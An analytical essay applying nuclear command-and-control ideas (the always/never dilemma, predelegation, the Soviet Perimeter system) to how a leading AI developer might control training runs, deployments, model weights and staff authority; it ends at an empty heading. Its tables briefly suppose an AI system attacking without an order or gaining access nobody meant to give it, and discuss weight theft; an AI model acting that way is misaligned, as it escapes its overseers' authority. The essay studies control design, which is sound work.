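# The Always/Never Dilemma: Nuclear Command and Control as a Model for a Leading AI Developer

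## The always and never requirements, and what they mean for an AI developer

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, equipment and communications that a state's leaders use to manage their nuclear weapons and to order or withhold their use. The weapons must always work when someone entitled to order their use does so, even during an attack, and they must never detonate or launch at any other time. Political scientists and weapon engineers call these two demands the always/never problem, or dilemma, because most measures that help meet one make the other harder to meet.

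A dominant AI developer, meaning a company or state project whose AI systems are well ahead of all others, would face a similar pair of demands. People who hope for such a leader want it to act decisively when it has to and never to act recklessly. Nuclear forces have had a version of this problem since the 1940s, so their record is an obvious source of guidance. How much of that record applies depends a good deal on the meaning of "never", which nuclear planners interpreted more narrowly than most people would want for AI.

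### Feaver's formulation

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, set out the always/never problem in two works of 1992. The book *Guarding the Guardians* studied civilian control over US nuclear weapons. The article *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* offered a general framework for newer nuclear states because reliable data on their arrangements were scarce. Feaver (2017) summarized the problem for a Senate committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*. The always requirement, he explained, comes from deterrence. If an adversary believes that a well-designed first strike could leave the arsenal unusable, it has a strong reason to strike first, and early in a crisis. The president must therefore have a workable option under severe time pressure, and even after a devastating attack on the country. The never requirement comes from the size of the harm, because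 a single detonation would be a disaster in itself and could start an escalation that threatens civilization.

The always requirement is conditional. It concerns what happens once a valid order exists, and leaves open whether anyone should give one.

American weapon designers use the same two words. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the laboratories that engineer US warheads, completed a documentary titled *Always/Never* in 2010 (Burr, 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*). According to Sandia's announcement of *Always/Never*, the title stands for what policymakers wanted after the Second World War: weapons that would always work on command and never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malicious intent. A deputy director of the laboratory added that the commitment "still pervades Sandia today". The journalist Eric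 Schlosser brought the phrase to general readers in *Command and Control* (2013), a history that gives the Sandia engineers a prominent place, according to commentary at The President and the Bomb.

Engineers apply the always and never requirements to the single weapon. The rule in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, is that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Feaver applies the requirements to the whole system, including the radio links, the crews and the president's advisers. Even a perfect bomb is useless if the order never reaches the crew. Elsewhere, the handbook also applies both requirements to the whole system, and lists the authorized *termination* of nuclear operations alongside their authorized start.

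### Positive control, negative control, and the two parts of "never"

Measures that serve the always requirement, such as hardened communications and trained crews, are usually called positive control, and those that serve the never requirement, such as locks, codes and rules that require more than one person, are called negative control. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, ties the two terms to Feaver's problem (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). In his ideal balance, weapons would become usable exactly when the highest political authority decided to use them, and at no other time. Because communications can fail in war, no state can count on this ideal, and each has to decide how early to give the people who hold the weapons the ability to fire them.

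Arceneaux (2015) warns in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* that writers have used "positive control" and "negative control" with several meanings. The US Department of Defense directive that governs weapon safety and control, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), adds to the confusion because its "positive measures" include the safeguards and procedures that Narang would count as negative control.

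The never requirement covers accidental and unauthorized use, which need different remedies. Accidental use, in Feaver's definition as Arceneaux quotes it, comes from "sloppy handling, faulty design, or some other cause". Unauthorized use occurs when military personnel deliberately use the weapons without proper authorization from the civilian leadership. Arceneaux describes two ways this can happen. A person or group may subvert the chain of command for their own ends, or a field commander close to defeat may fire because they expect to lose if they wait for permission. Such a commander may be loyal and competent, so screening out people of bad character is not enough to prevent unauthorized use. Feaver also had a category for third-party use, by someone outside the chain of command, which Arceneaux leaves aside. This category matters more for AI, because a thief may only need to copy files.

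Engineers can guard against accidents by designing the weapon so that a fall or a fire does not set it off. Feaver describes sensors that block detonation unless the weapon goes through the physical sequence of an intended use. These sensors don't stop a crew that launches the weapon properly but without permission. Preventing an unauthorized launch requires ways to check that an order is genuine and, on some weapons, permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that keep a weapon from being armed or launched until someone elsewhere supplies the code.

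Official standards for "never" allow some remaining risk. Under the Department of Defense's directive, the services are to "prevent" accidental, deliberate unauthorized and inadvertent acts, and the directive's glossary defines *prevent* as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not occur.

### Why the demands conflict

Safeguards that prevent unauthorized launches can also block authorized ones. A coded lock stops a thief, but it also stops an honest crew if the code doesn't arrive. A procedure strict enough to reject every forged order will sometimes reject a genuine one that arrives garbled. A launch that needs a second official's approval fails if that official is dead or out of reach. Better engineering can reduce the conflict between the two requirements but can't remove it.

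Feaver says a system may "fail safe" or "fail impotent". The weapon can stay where it is in both cases, but the failure counts as impotence if someone had given a valid order to use it. Narang adds the opposite case, a force that fails deadly, in which the people holding the weapons can still fire them after they lose contact with the centre.

Measures that favour "always" can also weaken "never". Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives the example of predelegation, in which leaders give subordinates permission in advance to fire under stated conditions. This shortens the response to an attack, but it removes layers of authorization and so makes unwanted use more likely. His example of favouring "never" is heavy administrative oversight, which leaves the arsenal slower and easier to destroy before it can respond.

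Accident safety also involves a tradeoff, though a less obvious one. In the 1980s, weapon designers and safety experts wanted to use a less sensitive explosive in the W-88, a warhead for the Trident submarine missile, so that an accident would be less likely to scatter plutonium or detonate the warhead. The explosive would have made the warhead heavier, so the missile would have had a shorter range or carried fewer warheads. The Navy overruled the designers and safety experts, as Burr recounts.

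Some measures help meet both the always and never requirements. Reliable communications carry valid orders and make it easier to check suspicious ones. Feaver thinks the best reforms give the president more time to decide without leaving the arsenal unusable in a crisis. He credits earlier generations with improvements that did not worsen the dilemma.

Other measures can make both requirements harder to meet. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which commanders restrict their subordinates so tightly that they cannot do their jobs, and the tighter the restrictions, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to find workarounds that their superiors don't know about or fully understand. A strict control may then leave the organization both slower and less safe than a milder one would. Burdensome computer security policies produce the same pattern, and there is no reason to expect AI companies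 to be exempt.

### The trade-off as expected loss

A short formula makes the conflict easier to handle. Let *p* be the chance in a given year that leaders issue a valid order, *m* the share of valid orders that the system fails to carry out, and *f* the yearly chance of wrongful use, by accident or without authorization. Let C(miss) and C(wrong) be the costs of a missed order and of a wrongful use. The expected loss per year is

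*p · m* · C(miss) + *f* · C(wrong)

*m* is the only one of these quantities that militaries can test. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* discusses an instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction defines a probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out. That is roughly 1 − *m*, leaving out failures of the weapon itself.

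We can compare two designs using invented figures, assuming a valid order comes on average once in a thousand years, so *p* = 0.001.

| Design | Valid orders missed (*m*) | Yearly chance of wrongful use (*f*) | Yearly chance of a missed order (*p · m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loose | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Moving from the strict design to the loose one lowers the yearly chance of a missed order by 9 in 100,000 and raises the yearly chance of wrongful use by 9.9 in 100,000. The loose design is therefore better only if a missed order does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a wrongful use. The strict design can still be the better choice even though it misses ten times as many orders, because orders are so rare.

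The answer depends heavily on *p*. If a valid order comes once in a hundred years, the loose design is better as soon as a missed order is more than 0.11 times as bad as a wrongful use. If it comes once in ten thousand years, a missed order must be more than 11 times as bad. Two planners who agree on how bad each error is and on every failure rate can still want opposite designs because one expects war and the other does not.

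The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but Feaver's argument about deterrence implies that it is not. An adversary who learns that the strict design misses one order in ten may become more willing to attack. If that doubles *p* for the strict design alone, the break-even ratio falls from 1.1 to about 0.5, even without counting the harm from the additional attacks. Much of C(miss) arguably belongs in this effect on *p*, because retaliation does not undo an attack that has already landed, and a reliable force is valuable mainly for the attacks it deters. But a loose design can raise *p* as well. Arceneaux points out that when a state readies its weapons early in a crisis, the adversary may read the preparations as hostile intent. Which design raises *p* more is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from one pair of rivals to the next.

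Another difficulty with *f* is that no one can observe the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. A force with the worse figure would still have about a 99% chance of getting through eighty years without a wrongful use. Exercises, by contrast, can reveal a 10% failure rate fairly quickly. So the case for the strict design rests on engineering analysis and argument, while test results can support the case for the loose one. This may help explain the judgment of Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer quoted by Burr, that for many decades command of the most destructive US forces leaned "much more strongly toward always".

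### What counts as "use" for an AI developer

Using a nuclear weapon is a single act that everyone recognizes, but an AI developer can take several actions that do serious harm or commit it to something hard to undo. The closest equivalents to nuclear use are starting a large training run (the long computation that produces a new model), deploying a model inside the organization, deploying it to the public, handing over model weights, and using a model against an adversary. Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. As with nuclear use, each of these acts can happen by accident or without authorization, or fail when it has been authorized.

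| Act | Missed valid order | Accident | Without authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Approvals stall a run that the leadership has decided on, and a rival catches up | A configuration error lets a run continue past its agreed limits | A team starts a run that the leadership has not approved |
| Deploying a model internally | Security staff cannot get the model they need during an attack | A model receives access to systems that nobody meant to give it | Staff put a model to work before its safety review |
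| Deploying a model publicly | A defensive tool reaches the public too late | The wrong version goes live | A manager releases a model over a standing hold |
| Handing over weights | An ally or a government with a valid claim does not receive them | Someone leaves a copy on an exposed server | An insider leaks them or an outsider steals them |
| Using a model against an adversary | The developer cannot disable a hostile system in time | A test spills over into real networks | An operator, or the AI system itself, attacks without an order |

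Using a model against an adversary is the closest match to a nuclear strike. Handing over weights comes next, since nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. A training run looks least like a strike, because the computation need not harm anyone by itself. It still belongs on the list because it creates the model that every later control has to contain, and because a model with access to tools during training can already act on the world.

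One difference from the nuclear case is who can give authorization. The Department of Defense can name the president in its one-sentence rule. At an AI company, a valid order might have to come from the chief executive, the board, a safety committee or a government, and until someone settles which, "never without authorization" has no definite meaning.

The other difference is frequency. A nuclear force may go a lifetime without a valid order, while an AI developer gives orders of this kind regularly. Suppose that the leadership gives twenty a year, and keep *m* and *f* as they were. The strict design now blocks two valid orders a year, and the loose design blocks one every five years. On these figures the strict design is worth having only if a wrongful use does more than about 18,000 times as much harm as a blocked order. In practice *f* would also rise with the number of acts, which favours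 strictness. The harm may well be that much greater if the wrongful use is a catastrophe and the blocked order only delays a product. But the developer will still be under pressure to loosen the design, because strictness causes delays that everybody notices every few months, while its benefit is a disaster that does not happen. A nuclear force in peacetime is under much less of that pressure.

People who argue that the world would be safer with a single AI leader tend to give two reasons. With no rival close behind, the leader could slow down and hold back systems it does not understand. It could also use its systems, the strongest available, to intervene when someone else was about to cause a disaster, for example by defending against a hostile state's AI. The restraint falls under the never requirement and the intervention under the always requirement, and the argument needs both. A careful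 leader that cannot act in time will do little to prevent disasters caused by others, while one that acts readily but badly is itself the danger, with no rival strong enough to check it.

### Three readings of "never"

"Never" can mean never by accident, never without authorization, or never recklessly. An act is reckless here if a careful person with the information available at the time would not have ordered it. A reckless act can be intentional, properly authorized and carried out without error.

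Designers built nuclear systems for the first two readings. The four surety standards in the Department of Defense directive cover weapons in accidents, deliberate arming or launch without a proper order, inadvertent arming or launch, and physical security. No standard covers an unwise order from the president, and the one on deliberate launch expressly exempts action that a competent authority has directed. Paul Davis, a RAND researcher who once held a senior post in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, argues in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019) that a decision should be legitimate, rational and well informed as well as authorized. He maintains that most of the work has nevertheless gone into carrying out whatever the president decides. Feaver leaves the president's wisdom to what he calls the human element, which he thinks would matter most in the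 end.

One reason for the omission was that any device or official with the power to stop an unwise order can also stop a wise one. Protection against recklessness therefore makes the always requirement harder to meet, as every other negative control does. It also raises the question of who is entitled to overrule an elected president. The military trains its members to refuse illegal orders, but this does not guard against a foolish order that is legal.

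The expected-loss formula has the same gap. It counts a reckless order from the right person towards *p*, as a valid order, and treats a failure to carry it out as a miss. To fix this, suppose that 5% of valid orders are reckless and that carrying one out does as much harm as an unauthorized use. Under the strict design, the yearly chance of a reckless but authorized use is then 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 1 in 22,000. That is 45 times *f*, the combined chance of accidental and unauthorized use. Better locks and stricter authentication could reduce *f* from one in a million to one in a billion, and the total would hardly change. The strict design blocks a tenth of the reckless orders, but only because it blocks a tenth of all valid orders.

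Most people have this third reading in mind for an AI developer. They worry less about a rogue employee than about a chief executive who approves a dangerous training run with all the required signatures in place. At twenty orders a year and the same 5%, the leadership would give one reckless order a year on average, and access controls would not stop it.

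## Assertive and delegative control: who can act, and when

The balance between "always" and "never" depends largely on who can physically fire the weapons, and how early. Under assertive control, top leaders keep that ability to themselves until late in a crisis. Under delegative control, subordinates have it early in a crisis or even in peacetime. Ability means the physical or technical power to carry out an act. Authority is the right to order it, and a person can have either without the other.

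### Authority without ability, and the reverse

The crew of a British Trident submarine has everything it needs to launch on board, according to Narang, and American submarine crews in the Cold War could also have fired after losing contact with Washington. The ability to launch did not give crews the authority to do so. Britain provides that authority in writing. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers's chapter in the Carnegie Endowment's 2017 volume *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, describes the "letter of last resort", a handwritten note in which the prime minister tells a submarine commander what to do in a nuclear war. The letter normally stays locked in a safe, presumably unread.

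A president whose communications have failed is in the opposite position, with full authority but no ability to act on it. Pakistan's civilian leaders may be in that position permanently. In his 2015 paper, Arceneaux cites a legal provision that lets the country's top military officer replace the prime minister as head of the nuclear command if the civilians seem "incapacitated or compromised". He concludes that the army holds the real control, regardless of the official chain of command.

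Predelegation, or advance permission, transfers authority, while handing over assembled and unlocked weapons transfers ability. A state gains little by doing only one of these. A commander with advance permission but locked weapons can't retaliate, and a crew with usable weapons but no instructions must either do nothing or make up its own policy.

### Decapitation and the pressure to delegate

Leaders give up assertive control mainly because they fear decapitation, an attack that kills them or cuts them off from their forces. Feaver and Geers quote a 1978 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, on an attack that came while the president was in Washington. He could command the forces until he was killed, or he could try to escape and survive, "but not both".

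Feaver and Geers weigh predelegation against three alternatives:

- Presidential succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. It is slow, an attack might kill most of these people at once, and few of them would be ready to manage a nuclear war.
- Devolution would pass command from the president to the secretary of defense and then down through the military. Its legal basis is doubtful, and it could produce "multiple presidents" as communication links recover and fail again.
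- Communications hardened against every possible attack would cost too much, even if engineers could build them.

With predelegation, the president gives up almost nothing by comparison. The president keeps the legal authority, decides how narrow the permission is, and can take command back once contact is restored.

Under predelegation, a commander who may have to act alone needs everything required to issue a launch order that looks genuine to subordinates. This would also let the commander pass off an unauthorized order as an authorized one, so the never requirement depends on the integrity of a few officers.

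### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower reluctantly authorized predelegation on 22 May 1957. The military's instructions for carrying it out, declassified in 2001, permitted the armed forces to use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a specific decision by the president or by someone empowered to act for him. The situation also had to be one of those listed in the instructions, and the commander had to follow the instructions' other terms.

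The permission went to a small group of senior officers Eisenhower called the "Authorizing Commanders". According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven heads of major commands, all three- and four-star officers, held this authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. In November 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Thomas Gates, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, that he had drafted parts of the documents himself. He asked for "the utmost discretion" and told Gates to find a way to brief the commanders so that all would be "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit of these instructions".

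He had reason to worry about the spirit in which officers would use their authority. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the bomber force, had argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and he later believed he had gained this authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. That would mean starting a nuclear war based on a warning, which is very different from retaliating after an attack has killed the president. An officer who thinks he is only doing his job properly can move from one to the other without being disloyal.

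Eisenhower also worried about allies. The case for predelegation was strongest for nuclear-armed air-defence missiles, because crews had very little time to hit an incoming bomber and the missiles would explode mostly over the United States and Canada, where they were less likely to provoke escalation than on enemy soil. But those explosions would put friendly territory at risk. At a June 1958 meeting on these weapons, Eisenhower spoke of the weakness of coalitions and recalled Clausewitz's teaching that war is a political act, so civil authorities would want control.

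Predelegation expanded beyond defensive uses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the NATO commander, General Lauris Norstad, had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets attacked Western Europe. By 1968 a plan called Furtherance provided for "a full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or could not be found. That October, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the countries, answering a conventional (non-nuclear) attack only with conventional weapons, and replacing the single document with two. The first two changes imply that commanders acting under the old text might have destroyed a country that had not attacked, or answered a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. China and the Soviet Union were open rivals by then, so instructions that treated them as a single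 enemy were out of date.

In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these permissions. War planners were still discussing predelegation in the 1980s, and the public does not know whether any of it is still in effect.

### Feaver's explanation

In his 1992 article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, Feaver tried to predict which arrangement a new nuclear state would choose. He gave two main reasons, which Arceneaux quotes and then tests.

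One factor is time-urgency, the degree to which leaders need the arsenal ready for immediate use. It depends on how likely they think war is, how vulnerable their weapons and command system are, and what they want the arsenal for. A few exposed missiles, for example, create more urgency than a varied force that can survive an attack. Feaver expected greater urgency to lead to more delegation.

The other factor is the relationship between politicians and soldiers before a country acquires nuclear weapons. Feaver expected delegation where the military is strong but stays out of politics, and assertive control where there is a history of coups or of leaders politicizing the armed forces. A leader who fears a coup would not want to give potential plotters control of a nuclear weapon.

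India and Pakistan did the opposite of what their civil-military relations would suggest. India has not had a coup attempt since independence in 1947, yet its civilians kept custody of the warheads and largely shut the military out of nuclear decisions. Pakistan's army took power in 1958 and again in 1977, yet its officers had far more ability to use the weapons. Time-urgency explains the difference little better, because both countries faced it and only Pakistan leaned towards delegation. Each had a stronger neighbour to fear (India for Pakistan, China for India), they share a border, and India's reliance on bombers left its force fairly exposed.

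Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and the result depends partly on who counts as a leader. Where generals run the state, weapons held by the army may still be under the leadership's control. Arceneaux acknowledges that the terms "assertive" and "delegative" usually assume civilian leaders, which Pakistan often did not have.

### When states delegate

Arceneaux and Narang both came to think that the choice between assertive and delegative control was too static. The military eventually has to fire the weapon, so they ask when each state gives it the ability to do so. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux sorts states by this timing and adds a middle category, conditional control.

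| | Delegative | Conditional | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| When subordinates gain the ability | In peacetime | Early in a crisis | Late in a crisis |
| Administrative control | Decentralized | Central in peacetime, decentralized in a crisis | Central |
| Warheads and missiles | Assembled and mounted | Apart but close together | Apart and dispersed |
| Technical locks | Few or none | Modest, with no lasting barrier in a crisis | Extensive |
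| Main danger | Accident or unauthorized use | Unintended escalation | Decapitation |

Conditional control is a compromise between assertive and delegative control, but it loosens control during a crisis, when both sides are more likely than usual to misread what they see. If a state starts mounting warheads as a precaution, its adversary may think an attack is coming and strike first. Military officers also gain influence over events just when politicians most need to keep control of them.

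Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, criticized earlier theories for not explaining which factor prevails when a state's external threats favor one form of control and its domestic politics favor the other. His own theory ranks the factors. It predicts that a state with a nearby enemy that has stronger conventional forces will delegate in peacetime if its regime is secure at home, and early in a crisis if it is not. A state that faces only domestic threats will choose assertive control. If a state faces neither kind of threat, the outcome depends on how much autonomy the military has, because officers generally prefer delegation.

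The theory gives external threats a larger role than his 2015 test did, probably because he now measures them differently. He looks at conventional strength where the fighting would take place and at whether an army could cross the terrain. This takes into account the protection India gets from its mountainous border with China, which a comparison of total national power would miss. This approach is more plausible, but there have only ever been about ten nuclear states, and a theory with three variables can fit so few cases without the fit being strong evidence for it.

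Narang ties the timing of delegation to what a state wants its weapons for. A state that threatens to use nuclear weapons first against an invasion has to delegate early, before it loses contact with its units. South Africa planned to reveal or test a bomb to draw the United States into a war it was losing, so it would have involved its operators midway through the conflict, if at all. China appears willing to absorb a nuclear strike before it hands over the ability to launch.

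The United States and China are at opposite ends of this range, but in Narang's view both need very reliable systems. A country that delegates in peacetime has to trust its crews and procedures every day, while one that waits until after an attack to delegate needs communications that still work then. States that lack the resources for either approach tend to switch abruptly to delegation early in a crisis, giving usable weapons to units with little practice in handling them.

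### Pakistan, India and North Korea

By most accounts, Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime. Accounts of what would happen in a war with India are mostly inference. Narang expects the army to assemble its short-range battlefield missiles once Indian forces mobilize, and to leave the units able to fire even if the rules still require an order. He cites Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, who has suggested that these missiles must remain usable if communications fail. Narang warns that Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a battery would have to judge whether the state's survival was at stake. This prospect may deter India, as it is partly meant to.

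India's rules are better documented. Its doctrine reserves authorization for the civilian leadership, and the military command responsible for nuclear forces needs approval before it can even coordinate with the civilian agencies that hold the warheads. India's direction is less certain. Narang thinks it may now delegate earlier than it once planned, and that its submarine crews may be able to launch as soon as they go to sea. A country can therefore have assertive control over one part of its force and delegative control over another.

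North Korea's September 2022 law on its nuclear forces gives the head of state "all decisive powers concerning nuclear weapons", as Arceneaux quotes it, and allows nuclear use in response to an attack that is only imminent. The passage on decisive powers settles who has the authority to use the weapons, but not who would be able to use them in a war. Arceneaux classes North Korea as conditional, on what he calls limited evidence. It fears a disarming first strike, its doctrine stresses pre-emption, and outsiders have found no sign of technical locks. Narang argues that Kim Jong Un could reasonably delegate early, or arrange an automatic response, because he might lose contact with his missile units almost at once. Both reason from what would make sense for Kim, but a dictator who fears his own officers might consider delegation a greater risk than an arsenal that fails after his death.

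### Nuclear and cyber predelegation compared

Feaver and Geers ask whether military cyber units should have advance permission of the kind Eisenhower gave. They find that cyber attacks, like nuclear ones, arrive quickly and often surprise the victim, and that few political leaders understand either technology well enough to direct a response. In some respects the pressure to delegate is greater in the cyber case. Malicious code can do its damage before a local commander has collected any evidence, so permission may have to extend further down the ranks, or to automatic defences. The conditions would also have to be looser than Eisenhower's, because nobody can foresee the form of the next attack.

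Two differences between nuclear and cyber attacks weaken the case for predelegation in cyber operations. A ballistic missile's origin can be identified, while a cyber attacker can hide by working through other people's computers. Cyber attacks also do less harm, and the harm is often temporary, so the risks of predelegation are harder to justify. Feaver and Geers conclude that advance permission should mostly be for defence.

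A defender can usually stop an attack without knowing who is behind it. In 2008 the Pentagon found malicious code on its networks and never established its origin with certainty, but it knew a flash drive had carried the code in, so it could still ban the drives worldwide. Acting on other people's computers needs more care. When the US government dismantled the Coreflood network of hijacked machines in 2011, it had to notify users and get their authorization before removing the malware. For emergencies, Feaver and Geers outline escalating responses, from discarding hostile traffic to stopping one process on the attacking machine to shutting that machine down. The stronger responses require more certainty, since the machine may also be running a hospital's systems.

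### What an AI developer's staff should be able to do

Nuclear states start with weapons under lock and decide when to release them. An AI developer probably starts with many engineers able to copy, alter or deploy a model without the authority to do so, because they need broad access to computers to do their jobs. A developer that wants assertive control has to take that ability away from people who are used to having it.

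The developer also has to leave some authority with the staff on duty. Suppose an intruder starts copying a model's weights, which take up one terabyte, over a link that carries ten gigabits per second. The transfer takes about thirteen minutes. If only the chief executive can decide to stop it, and waking and briefing the chief executive takes half an hour, the intruder will have all the weights before anyone is allowed to act.

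The cost of a false alarm also matters. If cutting the link by mistake costs $100,000 in lost work and the theft would cost $1 billion, a staff member who can prevent the theft by cutting the link should do so whenever the chance of a real theft is above one in ten thousand. These figures are invented, but acting at once could still be justified if the ratio were far less favourable.

| Decision | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting wrongly | Who should hold it |
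|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a compromised system | The intruder spreads | An outage | Staff on duty |
| Blocking a suspected transfer of weights | The copy is gone for good | An interrupted transfer | Staff on duty |
| Suspending a colleague's access | An insider finishes the job | A day's lost work and some resentment | Staff on duty, with prompt review |
| Reconnecting a system after an attack | A longer outage | The intruder regains access | A senior security officer |
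| Disabling an attacker's machine elsewhere | The attack may continue | Harm to a bystander, or a conflict with a state | The chief executive, with whatever government approval the law requires |
| Starting a large training run, releasing a model or handing over weights | Usually delay | Possibly permanent harm | The chief executive and the board |

The staff on duty make the decisions that are urgent, confined to the developer's own systems and easy to undo. This follows Feaver and Geers's preference for defensive predelegation. They could treat most cyber harm as temporary, but a developer cannot undo the theft of its model weights. The case for letting staff block a transfer is therefore stronger than the case Feaver and Geers considered.

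Eisenhower's experience suggests that the permission should go to named posts, list the situations it covers, and come with the matching technical access, because a night-shift engineer who is allowed to cut a link but lacks the password cannot do it. Its limits should also be clear enough that a zealous reader cannot stretch them. Someone like LeMay could take "Respond to attacks on the weights" as permission to break into a rival's network before the rival attacks, so "Disconnect any machine that we own" is safer wording. The Furtherance plan shows why someone should review the text often.

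Decapitation is also easier to bring about at a company. An attacker can do it without killing anyone, by striking while the chief executive is on a long flight or by taking over the messaging system executives use to give orders. A boardroom dispute could create the problem of multiple presidents, with two people claiming to be in charge and staff unsure whom to obey. Staff who already have permission to act can do so during the first hours of either emergency.

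The hard case is a system that outsiders depend on. If hospitals or power companies rely on the developer's models, cutting off a compromised model could cause deaths, and the harm from a wrongful cut-off is no longer small. Staff would then need narrower options, such as switching customers to an older model, which the developer would have to prepare beforehand.

### Does a lead buy time?

Some people hope that a developer without a close rival could keep all the important decisions at the top, because nothing would force it to hurry. Feaver's account of time-urgency supports this hope. So does the example of China, which in Narang's view can delegate late partly because it faces no severe conventional threat.

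The argument holds for the bottom row of the table. A developer two years ahead can take a month to decide whether to start a training run or release a model, so it has little excuse for leaving the decision to a project manager.

A long lead over competitors does not give the developer more time to defend itself. An intruder, an insider or a malfunctioning system can act just as fast when the nearest competitor is two years behind as when it is two months behind. A long lead may even make theft more likely, since the weights are then worth more to everyone who lacks them. Nor does a lead give the developer more time for the interventions that make a single leader attractive, because the time available to stop someone else's disaster depends on how fast that disaster unfolds.

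Having time also does not ensure that leaders will use it well. In Arceneaux's theory, the rulers of a state without a dangerous neighbour adopt assertive control when they fear rivals at home, partly to keep those rivals weak and to ensure that the weapons serve the regime. A chief executive who faces no outside competition might centralize control for similar reasons. Centralizing control would still protect against unauthorized acts by staff, but it would also remove the people who might have hesitated to carry out a reckless order.

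## Delegating to machines: automatic launch systems and AI agents

Predelegation to people works only if those people survive and can still reach their forces. A state that doubts they will can also delegate to equipment that detects an attack and helps pass on the launch order. The Soviet Union did so, at least in part, with Perimeter, a system Western writers usually call Dead Hand.

### How Perimeter is supposed to work

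*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of automation and nuclear stability, draws its account of Perimeter from journalism and interviews with former Soviet officials. In peacetime the system was off, and someone in authority had to activate it in a crisis. It then went through these steps:

1. Sensors for light, radiation, seismic shock and pressure watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
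2. If they registered one, the system checked its communications with the General Staff, the military high command.
3. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority went directly to duty officers in an underground bunker.
4. Those officers could then launch special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missile silos.

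Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, described the waiting period differently. In his version, the system shut down if the link to the General Staff still worked and no further signs of attack appeared during the wait. If the link had failed, authority moved to the bunker at once.

In both versions, the machine controls who may launch but does not make the decision to launch. It gives a few officers the authority and the ability at the same time, when they previously had neither.

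### Why it was meant to let leaders wait

The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, although a system built to deter the United States should have been public. According to former Soviet officers, it was meant to change their own leaders' behavior. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning may feel he has to fire his missiles before he loses them. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait for better information, because retaliation no longer depended on his survival.

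Soviet leaders had reason to feel this pressure. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews with Cold War planners, including the missile designer Viktor Surikov. He said in 1993 that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because the people who knew the systems best did not believe the Soviet Union could absorb an attack and then respond effectively.

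The more likely a leader is to be able to retaliate later, the surer he needs to be of an attack before firing at once. Suppose he believes an attack is under way with probability *q*, and that retaliation would still succeed with probability *r* if he waits. If failing to retaliate and starting a war by mistake are equally bad, firing at once is the better choice only when *q* is above 1/(2 − *r*). That threshold rises from 50% when he has no chance of retaliating later to about 91% when he has a 90% chance.

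In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missile launches with the "highest" confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50 and correctly reported a malfunction. A leader who shared Petrov's estimate would have been right at the threshold for firing if they had no faith in later retaliation, but far below it if they trusted Perimeter to retaliate.

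Perimeter was therefore an "always" measure that was also supposed to prevent a reckless launch. But that second benefit depends on the system itself rarely being wrong. Anthony Barrett's 2016 report for RAND, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that there would be little chance to override such a system once it had been triggered.

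### How far the sources agree

Former Soviet officials contradict one another about whether Perimeter ever went into service. Surikov told Hines that he and his subordinates designed an automatic trigger that would launch the command rockets if the leadership was dead or cut off. Two of his superiors approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". General Andrian Danilevich also said that the Soviets rejected an automatic system as too dangerous. Yet Korobushin had told Hines months earlier that a system existed, and Vitalii Kataev, a senior Party official for defence industry, said it was operational.

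These accounts are consistent if the Soviets rejected a fully automatic trigger and deployed a version that left the last step to a crew. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* allows for this reading but says the accounts are ambiguous about how automated the system was. Some of the evidence is also weak. The record of Surikov's interview is a summary Hines wrote from notes, and he and his colleagues warn that their records vary in detail and completeness.

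There is better evidence that Perimeter is in service now. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, cites the defence ministry's website, which dates the system's introduction to 1986, and a 2011 interview in which the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that it was still on duty. Ryabikhin treats nearly everything else as rumour, including a claim that the central component runs on AI software. The system's existence is well established, and its crew probably has a role, but the exact conditions for launch are uncertain.

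### The pledges to keep humans in control

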